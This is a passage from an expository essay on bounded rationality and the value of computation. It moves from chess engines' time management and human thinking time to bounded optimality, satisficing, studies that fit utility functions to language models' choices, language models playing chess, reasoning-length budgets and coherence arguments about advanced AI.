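2. It expects to keep half of each tree for the next move, so it aims for 120,000 positions in total.
3. If 70,000 are already in the tree, it needs 50,000 more, which takes 2.5 seconds.
4. Searches usually end early, after about 70% of the time allowed, so it allows 3.6 seconds.

The program updates its estimates of speed, reuse and early stopping during the game. By default, no move may take more than 30% of the available time.

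Leela ends a search early when no other move could overtake the most visited one in the remaining simulations. More simulations would then have no value for the current choice, although they might still help with the next move. Otherwise, this method doesn't account for how much a position would benefit from more search. The developers suggested that equal tree sizes might not be the best target.

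Stockfish sets both a target and a maximum. When a game has no added time and no fixed number of moves, the 2022 source code of Stockfish makes the target roughly this fraction of the remaining time:

$$0.012+0.0039\,(\text{ply}+3)^{0.45}.$$

Stockfish's target time for a move is 1.8% of the time left at the start of the game and 3.3% after 40 plies. With 60 seconds left at ply 40, the target is about 2 seconds. The maximum is seven times that, or about 14 seconds, and can never exceed 80% of the time on the clock. Within these limits, Stockfish searches longer when its preferred move keeps changing or its score is falling. These signs that more search might change its choice take little computation to detect. In a later version of Stockfish, the constants in this calculation also depend on the logarithm of the time left.

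Checking the clock takes time, so Stockfish does it only after searching a certain number of positions. It once lost a championship game because it checked too late. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250224-1815* (2025) records that slow access to endgame tables had kept the engine from searching even 512 positions in over a second. The developers added another check after each round of iterative deepening.

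### Whether people think longer where it helps

People can't calculate the value of a computation exactly either, but they may still think for longer when that value is higher. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this on 12.5 million Lichess games. For each position, they found the moves Stockfish chose after a one-ply search and after a much deeper one. They evaluated both moves with 15-ply searches and converted the difference into a probability of winning. In one example, the move from the shallow search captured a pawn with the queen but missed a forced checkmate, so the benefit of thinking was large. When both searches chose the same move, the benefit was zero.

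Players took longer when the benefit was larger, at every time limit. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move increased by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or 1.1% of the starting time in both. The relationship was slightly stronger for better players.

Before searching deeper, a player can only judge how likely the search is to change their choice. Russek and colleagues therefore calculated the expected benefit of searching deeper, treating each move's true value as uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer in uncertain positions even when their first choice turned out to be best.

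They also measured how much using up time reduces a player's chance of winning, based on how winning rates fell as players' clocks ran down. Each extra second reduces the chance more than the last, and the reduction is larger when less time remains. A player who weighed this loss against the benefit of thinking would behave much like the actual players, whose thinking time rose more and more slowly as the benefit increased. But actual players responded less to the time remaining than this model predicted, and they were slowest in the middle of the game.

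These results are good evidence that people adjust their thinking time in the right direction, but not that they use their time well overall. The rank correlation between thinking time and benefit was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation has other causes. The study also can't establish what players were responding to. They may simply slow down when a position looks complicated, which would usually be a good rule.

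### The cost of choosing computations

If a program spends time worth 0.004 working out that a search has a net value of 0.003, it would have done better to skip the calculation. But to know that in advance, it would have to estimate the value of the calculation, which also takes time, and so on without end. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, this infinite regress can be represented as a single problem in which the agent's choice is optimal given how it perceives its options. An optimal choice can therefore be defined despite the regress, but a limited agent still needs a procedure for finding one.

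Even a single step of the regress can be hard. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) give the example of a newspaper company that has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, the best plan is completely different, because the company can save 4 by spending all six on the third city.

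With many cities, this problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving all such problems. This one would be easy if each extra hour always saved less than the one before, but algorithms often run for a long time before they improve anything. The example of the sacrifice was difficult for the same reason, since no single computation was worthwhile by itself.

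Uncertainty about the results adds a separate difficulty. In another of their examples, a robot can dig at one of three sites or stay where it is. Staying is worth 1, and the robot has five units of time for tests.

| Site | Chance of metal | Value if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| B, silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| C, copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

Finding nothing is worth 0. The tests for silver and copper are always right, while the test for gold is wrong one time in 15. Without testing, the robot should dig at B, which gives an expected utility of 1.5. The best plan is to test B first, then test A if B has silver, or C if it doesn't. This raises the expected utility to about 2.28. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing the first test in such problems is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even if each option has at most one test and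 is worth −1, 0 or 1 once its value is known.

Tuisov likewise notes that finding the best sequence of computations is generally as hard as the original search problem. Like the complexity results for chess, these theorems allow for rules that need little computation and work well in practice, such as the one Hay and colleagues used in Go. But the theorems make it unreasonable to require that an agent always choose its computations optimally.

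### Judging programs instead of decisions

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), responded by changing what the theory evaluates. They distinguished four standards of rationality:

- Perfect rationality requires an agent to take the best action at every moment, given its information. It ignores the time needed to find that action, so it in effect assumes logical omniscience.
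- Calculative rationality requires an agent to work out eventually what would have been the best action when it started. A program that searched chess to the end would meet this standard, though it might take $10^{50}$ times too long.
- Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of computations and action for each decision. This is close to Good's type II rationality, and it leads to the regress.
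- Bounded optimality requires an agent's program to do at least as well as any other program that its machine could run.

To define bounded optimality, let $L_M$ be the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and let $\mathbf{E}$ be a set of situations with a probability for each. Write $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ for the expected utility of running program $l$ in those situations. A bounded-optimal program is then

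$$l^*=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Judging whole programs is still expected-utility maximisation, but over programs instead of actions. The time a program takes counts against it only through its results, so a chess program that calculates perfect moves but loses every game on time scores zero.

The definition also avoids the regress, because a program doesn't have to prove that its computations were worthwhile. If an elaborate method of choosing computations wastes too much time, a program that uses it will score worse than one with a simpler rule. Some program always meets the standard, because a machine can hold only finitely many different programs and at least one of them must have the highest expected score. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{2^{26}}$ possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

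### Sorting letters

Russell and Subramanian showed how to find the best program for a simple mail-sorting machine. The machine has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives, and it can run several recognition methods one after another. When time runs out, it uses the answer from the most accurate method it has completed.

Suppose a machine can read a letter with a fast method that takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, or a slow one that takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the current letter is worth nothing if the machine hasn't read it before the next one arrives.

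| Program | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Slow only | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.66 |

In the last row, the fast answer is ready after 1 second and the slow one after 6. Running the fast method first delays the slow one, but it provides an answer if the letter arrives early. If the arrival time were known, the machine should run only the most accurate method that would finish in time. It should also run only one method if there is no deadline and each second of delay lowers utility by a fixed amount.

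For unpredictable deadlines, Russell and Subramanian gave an algorithm that uses dynamic programming, a form of backward induction, to find the best sequence. They tested it in a simulation with 40 neural networks that took between 1 and 40 seconds. At about six letters a minute, the rate at which sorting worked best, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

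They also considered a machine that has to learn the methods and estimate how accurate they are. If each learned method is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of accuracy is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_q$, the resulting program is at most $\varepsilon+2\varepsilon_q$ worse than the bounded-optimal one. The $2\varepsilon_q$ arises for the same reason as the $2\varepsilon$ limit for a single choice.

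### A standard that allows for faster machines

Few problems are this simple, so Russell and Subramanian proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is some constant $k$ such that, at every sufficiently high level of complexity, the program's worst result on a machine $k$ times as fast is at least as good as any other program's worst result on the original machine. Such a program may be inefficient, but faster hardware can make up for that.

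This version permits more general results, including one for unknown deadlines. Suppose a designer has the best programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and needs one program for an unknown deadline. She can run them in order and keep the best answer so far. If the deadline is 7 seconds, the program designed for 8 seconds would be good enough. Running all four programs takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or less than 4 seconds on a machine four times as fast. The same argument works for any deadline, so a machine four times as fast is always enough. Iterative deepening in chess uses a similar schedule.

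The drawback of this generality is that $k$ can be any constant. A standard that ignores constant factors may rate Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 as equally good, although the older version needs much more time to play as well. The worst-case definition is also uninformative for a single fixed problem, such as chess on an ordinary board, where complexity can't keep growing.

### Whether anyone can find the best program

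Choosing the best of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs looks far harder than choosing the best action, which may already be more than an agent can compute.

Russell and Subramanian accepted that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve for any large class of programs. They proposed asymptotic bounded optimality as a more practical aim, and expected learning to play a large part in finding good designs. Under their theory, a designer can search for a program before the agent has to act, when there is more time, and can spread the computation this takes over every decision the agent will make.

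Stockfish's developers test changes in games and keep those that help, so they can find a better program without knowing how far it is from the best one. Bounded optimality describes the program they are looking for but doesn't help them find it. Small changes to an existing program may never lead to a very different and better one.

Which program is bounded-optimal also depends on the situations in $\mathbf{E}$. A Go program could be bounded-optimal against ordinary opponents and still lose to an attacker who has found a blind spot like KataGo's. If such attackers are rare enough in $\mathbf{E}$, protecting against them may not be worth the computation. If a designer leaves them out by mistake, the program that is optimal for $\mathbf{E}$ may not be optimal for the opponents it actually faces.

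### Simon's satisficing

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, proposed a simpler theory, called satisficing, in the 1950s. A satisficing agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets its aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough. It doesn't have to compare every option, or even know how many there are.

In some problems, satisficing with the right aspiration level is also the best possible rule. Suppose each new option has a value drawn at random between 0 and 1, and examining it costs $c$. An agent with an option worth $x$ should keep looking if the expected improvement exceeds the cost. The next option is better with probability $1-x$, and then by $(1-x)/2$ on average. The two sides balance when

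$$\frac{(1-x)^2}{2}=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=1-\sqrt{2c}.$$

If $c$ is 0.02, the agent should accept anything above 0.8. On average, it will examine five options and get one worth 0.9, for a net value of 0.8.

In most problems nobody knows the right aspiration level, and finding it again raises the question of how much computation to use. Russell and Subramanian objected that satisficing describes many real decision-makers well but provides no general method for designing one. Researchers had calculated the best aspiration levels for some problems, but only by holding the rest of the agent's design fixed.

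In *Complexity and Satisficing* (2022), Yuval Salant and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether satisficing describes human behaviour. They used chess endings covered by tablebases and measured the complexity of a winning move by how many moves it takes to force checkmate. Satisficing and maximising can make opposite predictions when a player has several winning moves and misjudges the complicated ones more often. A maximiser, who chooses the move that looks best, may favour a complicated win because the larger error in its estimate can make it look best (the optimiser's curse). A satisficer is more likely to reject a complicated win because it may not look good enough.

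Salant and Spenkuch analysed hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players, found the pattern that satisficing predicts, and rejected the maximising models. But a player who maximises expected score and knows that he makes mistakes also has good reason to choose the simpler win. The evidence is therefore stronger against models in which maximisers ignore the mistakes they may make later than against maximisation in general.

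### Putting a price on information

Another theory keeps maximisation but charges the agent for departing from a default policy. If $p_0(a)$ is the probability that the agent would take action $a$ without thinking, it chooses the probabilities $p(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\frac1\beta\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the default policy, with the two policies in the opposite order from the formula for AlphaZero's visit counts. A larger $\beta$ means a smaller penalty for departing from the default.

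At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't increase the total. This requires $U(a)-\frac1\beta\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$ to be the same for every action, which gives

$$p(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}.$$

Suppose a player's first instinct strongly favours the worst of three moves:

| Move | Utility | Default | $\beta=20$ | $\beta=100$ |
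|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 70% | 40% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.55 | 25% | 39% | 3% |
| C | 0.60 | 5% | 21% | 97% |

Expected utility rises from 0.518 under the default policy to 0.541 and then 0.598. The player follows the default at $\beta = 0$ and always chooses C as $\beta$ grows without limit.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, connect this formula with satisficing. Their agent draws options at random from the default policy and accepts each one with a probability that rises with its utility $U$. If no option has a utility above 1, the acceptance probability is $e^{-\beta(1-U)}$, and the agent may draw the same option again, its choices follow the formula exactly. In their simulation, an agent had a million options with utilities spread like the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 50$, such an agent examines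 about 100 options on average and gets a utility of about 0.98. The search would take no longer with a billion options whose utilities were spread the same way.

The same mathematics can describe an opponent. After the best choice of $p$, the objective is worth

$$\frac1\beta\ln\sum_a p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}.$$

In the earlier example, the opponent has two replies, which leave the player with 0.9 and 0.2. If the default policy gives them equal probability, the formula gives the ordinary average of 0.55 at $\beta=0$. A negative $\beta$ gives more weight to the reply that is worse for the player. The value falls to 0.27 at $\beta=-10$ and 0.207 at $\beta=-100$, and approaches the minimax value of 0.2 as $\beta$ becomes more negative. The same formula therefore covers ordinary averaging, minimax and many possible opponents between them.

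The theory gives exact, convenient formulas, but the divergence is a poor measure of how much thinking a choice requires. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves, gives each the same default probability, and ends up certain that one of them forces checkmate. The divergence is $\ln 30$, or about 3.4, whether the mate takes one ply or 19. Ortega and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that their sampling agent can evaluate any option in the same small number of steps, but in chess, evaluating the moves is nearly all of the work.

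## Language models that choose without explicit utilities or search

Unlike a chess engine, a language model has no separate evaluation function, search or list of legal moves. It is a neural network that reads a text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. When asked for a move, it uses a learned policy, as a searchless chess network does, but this policy was not trained mainly to predict expected scores.

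Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a huge amount of human writing. They then train it further so that it more often gives answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. In this second stage, the training algorithm maximises an expected value, the average rating, but the finished model need not calculate a utility when it answers. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can partly serve as a search by comparing several moves and replies, but it is not guaranteed to consider any particular move.

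A language model might still approximate expected-utility maximisation in the sense of Savage's theorem if its choices are close to those of some agent with a utility function. Researchers test this by collecting many of the model's choices and checking whether one set of utilities fits them.

### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model to choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". To save computation, they sampled about 9,000 of the roughly 125,000 possible pairs, concentrating on those where the model's preference was close. They asked about each sampled pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

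They then gave each outcome $i$ a utility that varies randomly around a mean $m_i$ with variance $v_i$. The probability that the model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below

$$z=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}.$$

If two outcomes have mean utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, each with a variance of 0.18, the language model is expected to pick the first 84% of the time. Researchers fit the means and variances to the model's answers, then check them against pairs left out of the fit.

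Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted the option preferred by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, in 92.0% of these pairs. Utilities fitted to random answers had an accuracy of 50.3%. The fit was better for more capable models, and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$.

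These results are good evidence that the models' answers follow a fairly stable ranking. They are weaker evidence of maximisation, because a program that scored each sentence by how pleasant its words were would also rank outcomes consistently. The researchers also estimated the utilities from the internal activity of larger models with a simple linear formula. This suggests that the network contains this information, but not that it uses the information to choose.

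Lotteries are a more demanding test. Suppose the fitted utilities of \$100 and \$0 are 1 and −1. An even chance of either should then have a utility of 0. If the model's choices imply a utility of −0.3, the error is 0.3. The average error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. For events with unstated probabilities, the correlation was −0.68. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the possible Democratic winners' utilities, weighted by their chances. More capable models therefore came closer to the expected-utility rule, but these correlations don't measure how close they came.

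Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

### Wording, order and small improvements

Smaller models often answer "A" whichever outcome comes first, and larger ones sometimes do so when the options are close. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't let the model say it is indifferent. Averaging over both orders turns a repeated "A" into a 50% preference for each outcome, and doing so made the fitted utilities more accurate. In tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels and several rephrasings.

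Even when the correlation over 500 varied outcomes is strong, the comparisons that matter most can change a lot. The most publicised result was that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. One reader reran the published code and got a ratio of 6.2. The ratio fell to 1.7 when he added to each option that the people in the other option would die. The original question can be read as being about which piece of news is better, and the added wording makes it clearer that saving one group means losing the other.

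*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the main conclusions about countries no longer held once a model could answer that it was indifferent. The researchers also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

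A model's choices may be inconsistent because it has several rankings and the question determines which one it uses. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports this explanation with comparisons that varied the order, the wording and the role the model was asked to play. Models are also inconsistent when they judge options for someone else. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave models a description of a person's preferences and tested whether the models' answers fitted one set of dollar values.

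Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested newer models differently. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had the models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements. A model should pick a more desirable version over these statements at least as often as a less desirable one.

On average, only 59.5% of these sequences passed, although the models put two versions of the same outcome in the right order 97% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80%, and the study found that pass rates did not generally increase with model size.

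The test is strict, because one small dip makes a whole sequence fail. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained passed just 10% of the time, even though a monotonic curve explained 96% of the variation in its choices. A sequence that never changes also passes. Only 58% of Opus 4.6's sequences had a statistically reliable trend, and at least a fifth of its sequences passed without one. A flat sequence can be sensible, for instance when even the best version of an option is worse than the alternative. The pass rates are therefore a poor way to rank models, but a typical failure rate of 40% is still hard to reconcile with a single precise utility function.

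### Choices under risk, and choices that affect work

An agent may have consistent preferences and still handle risk badly. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a test with two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The researchers tell a model that people tend to prefer one of them, then offer it a choice between a lottery with an expected value of 10 and a safe payment of 10, 8 or 5. A cautious agent might accept the safe 5, but it should do so in either currency. A model that accepts 5 Tanas but rejects 5 Tenits gives up half the expected value because of the currency's name. The study attributes such biases to mimicry of people.

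Another approach is to estimate preferences and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines answers from a series of economic choice tests. Its model of choice has the form

$$p(a)=(1-\lambda)\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}+\frac{\lambda}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $\lambda$ is the chance of a lapse, in which the model picks at random. With $\beta=20$, $\lambda=0.1$ and two options worth 0.60 and 0.55, it picks the better one 71% of the time. The first part is the formula for an agent that pays for information, with equal default probabilities. This makes it possible to estimate how closely a language model approximates maximisation. However, if $\beta$ is low or $\lambda$ is high, the utilities explain little of what the model does.

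A model's stated probabilities should also match its decisions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and no answer earns 0. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of $p-3(1-p)$, so it should answer only if $p$ is above 75%. A model that reports 60% confidence and answers anyway either isn't maximising its expected score or isn't reporting the probability it acts on. A researcher can tell these apart by varying the penalty and checking whether the model's decisions change at the right thresholds.

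A model's preferences can also fail to affect its actions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the fitting procedure on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

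| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Request for special effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is consistent with no effect. The models could have done better work, since they did so when asked directly, and they did respond to harmful outcomes. An agent that cared about the outcomes and believed the offer should have tried harder for those it ranked higher. The models may not have believed the offer, but the experiment is still strong evidence against treating fitted utilities as goals that guide everything a model does.

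### General-purpose models at chess

Chess can be used to compare language models with programs that search. A chess engine generates its legal moves from the rules, but a language model has to work them out from a description of the game, and it often gets this wrong.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) reports a top rating of 758 on a scale calibrated to Chess.com, about the level of an average online player. Models that reason before answering did best. Some models never won, and lost every game because they made too many invalid moves or took too many turns in the conversation. The project's leaderboard, *LLM Chess*, uses games against an engine and against an opponent that moves at random, and notes that Chess.com ratings are not comparable with official international ones.

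*ChessArena* (2025) separates illegal moves from answers in the wrong format:

| Model and conditions | Legal moves supplied? | Wrong format | Illegal move | Legal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, standard | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o3, blindfold | No | 7.4% | 2.1% | 90.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 74.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
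| Qwen3-8B trained on chess, blitz | No | 0% | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on chess, blitz | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

If a model made illegal chess moves 2.1% of the time and lost the game at the first one, it would get through 40 moves only 43% of the time. Giving the model a list of legal moves removes most of these errors, but the model must still choose a good one. The 2026 version of *ChessArena* covers 13 models and over 800 games. None of the general-purpose models beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates amateur players, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

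In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a knockout chess tournament for eight leading models, the first event of its Game Arena. *Deep Research Report*, which appears to be machine-written and is a weak source, says that each model had four attempts to find a legal move before it forfeited the game. It also says that o3 beat Kimi K2 4–0, with every game ending within eight moves because Kimi K2 couldn't produce a legal move. Only one of the four quarter-finals had more games end in checkmate than in forfeits for illegal moves.

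A knockout with four games per match is a poor measure of strength, so Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised a ranking based on over a hundred matches between every pair of models. In 2026, Game Arena added poker, to test decisions under risk, and the social deduction game Werewolf (Google, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, 2026).

The ratings above mostly describe models from 2025, so they don't establish how well the newest ones play. There is less evidence on later models. *chessbench-llm-failures* (July 2026), a set of informal notes, reports that supplying the legal moves raised the rate of legal play from 8% to 73%, but results like this depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

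The lack of a search tree can't by itself explain such weak play, since Ruoss and colleagues' network also had none and was far stronger. That network learned from engine evaluations and only had to score legal moves. A general-purpose model learns about chess mostly from text, in which people seldom record the value of every alternative move.

### Reasoning length as a budget

For a model that reasons in writing, every extra token takes computation, so the length of the reasoning is a budget like the time on an engine's clock. Some developers let users set it. Ajayi and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off, using the share of sequences that never fell as the outcome improved:

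| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made the smallest GPT-5.4 model more consistent than the largest one without it, but GLM-4.5 became less consistent. More reasoning can hurt because a model may talk itself out of a good answer. Suppose each further round of reasoning corrects a wrong answer with probability $u$ and spoils a right one with probability $v$. Accuracy $p$ then changes to

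$$p'=p(1-v)+(1-p)u,$$

and after many rounds it approaches $u/(u+v)$. With $u=0.10$ and $v=0.05$, the limit is 67%. A model that starts at 50% improves, while one that starts at 80% falls to 78% after one round and keeps getting worse. On this simple account, long reasoning helps with hard questions and harms answers to easy ones.

Developers can train a model to stop reasoning by subtracting a small penalty from its reward for every token. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and accuracy on some kind of problem is 50% with no reasoning, then 70%, 80%, 85% and 87.5% after one, two, three and four thousand tokens. With a penalty of 0.04 per thousand tokens, the third thousand adds more to the expected reward than the penalty removes, but the fourth doesn't. Training favours stopping habits that score well on average, so the model doesn't have to calculate the value of each computation.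 This is close to bounded optimality. A fixed cap on length is simpler, but it gives easy and hard problems the same limit. If the penalty is large, the model may learn to give up on problems where the first few thousand tokens achieve nothing but another thousand would lead to the answer.

### Choosing among many answers

A program can also use computation to generate several separate answers. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers, and a second network, trained to judge quality, picks the one it scores highest. If each answer independently has a 0.2 probability of being correct, ten answers include at least one correct answer 89% of the time, and a perfect scorer would then pick a correct one.

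*LLM CHESS* quotes OpenAI's results for its o1 model on the AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 questions. The model averaged 11.1 correct with one answer per question, 12.5 when taking the most common of 64 answers, and 13.9 when using a learned scorer to choose among 1,000. The last improvement came from both a different method and about 16 times as many answers, so the figures don't show how much the scorer contributed.

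Selection can't find a right answer that the model almost never writes. If the chance is one in a million, a thousand attempts will produce it about 0.1% of the time. The scorer's own mistakes set another limit, because picking the highest score also selects for overestimates (the optimiser's curse). Suppose 20% of answers are right, and the scorer puts them above nearly all wrong ones, but one answer in a thousand is a wrong one that it scores highest of all:

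| Answers sampled | Chance that the selected answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

With a thousand answers to choose from, the program will probably find one that the scorer badly overrates, much as a trained attacker found positions that KataGo misjudged. The best number of answers therefore depends on the scorer's worst errors as well as its average accuracy. This limit disappears when a program can test answers exactly, for example by checking a formal proof.

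### Whether exploitation forces coherence

Some researchers expect capable agents to become expected-utility maximisers whatever their design, because others could exploit any inconsistency in their preferences. The standard example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with C, it pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, so it ends up with what it started with, minus three pennies. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the general aim of these arguments as finding a situation in which such an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

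Ajayi and colleagues' results include possible cycles of this kind. A model may pick outcome A over outcome B, B over an improved version of A, and the improved version over A. But many of the dips in their data are too small to reverse a choice, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is a reason to doubt that a model that answers survey questions this way would pay to trade.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first premise of an argument that sufficiently advanced agents will be representable as maximising expected utility. The first premise is that a theorem shows any agent which can't be represented this way is liable to choose a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have chosen. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid such plans. But the theorems usually cited, such as Savage's, cover only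 agents that satisfy their axioms, and don't establish that an agent which breaks one is liable to choose such a plan.

Thornley's main example is completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent violates it if, for example, it has no preference between a kayak and a horse, and adding \$10 to the kayak doesn't change this. If it were exactly indifferent, it would prefer the kayak with \$10 to the horse. A trader could offer this agent the horse for its kayak and \$10, and then a plain kayak for the horse, leaving it \$10 worse off. The agent can prevent this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down the kayak with \$10, so it refuses the plain kayak.

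Critics replied that the money pumps against cycles and incompleteness together amount to a theorem of the required kind. Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cycles, while expected utility requires the stronger condition that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent with gaps in its preferences can break that condition without cyclic preferences. The second pump fails against any agent that follows the rule. His objection to the premise seems right, although the rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. The rule also makes the agent look more like a maximiser from outside, because its choices after accepting the horse are consistent with a ranking that puts the horse first.

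AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) supports a weaker version of the coherence argument, concluding that advanced systems don't have to be coherent but are under some pressure to become more so. The strength of this pressure depends on how much harm an inconsistency does and how much computation it takes to remove. If a model's preferences form a cycle that nobody exploits, a bounded-optimal program might well keep it. But if a company lets the model negotiate purchases, sellers have a reason to look for cycles, and the company has a reason to remove any that sellers find.
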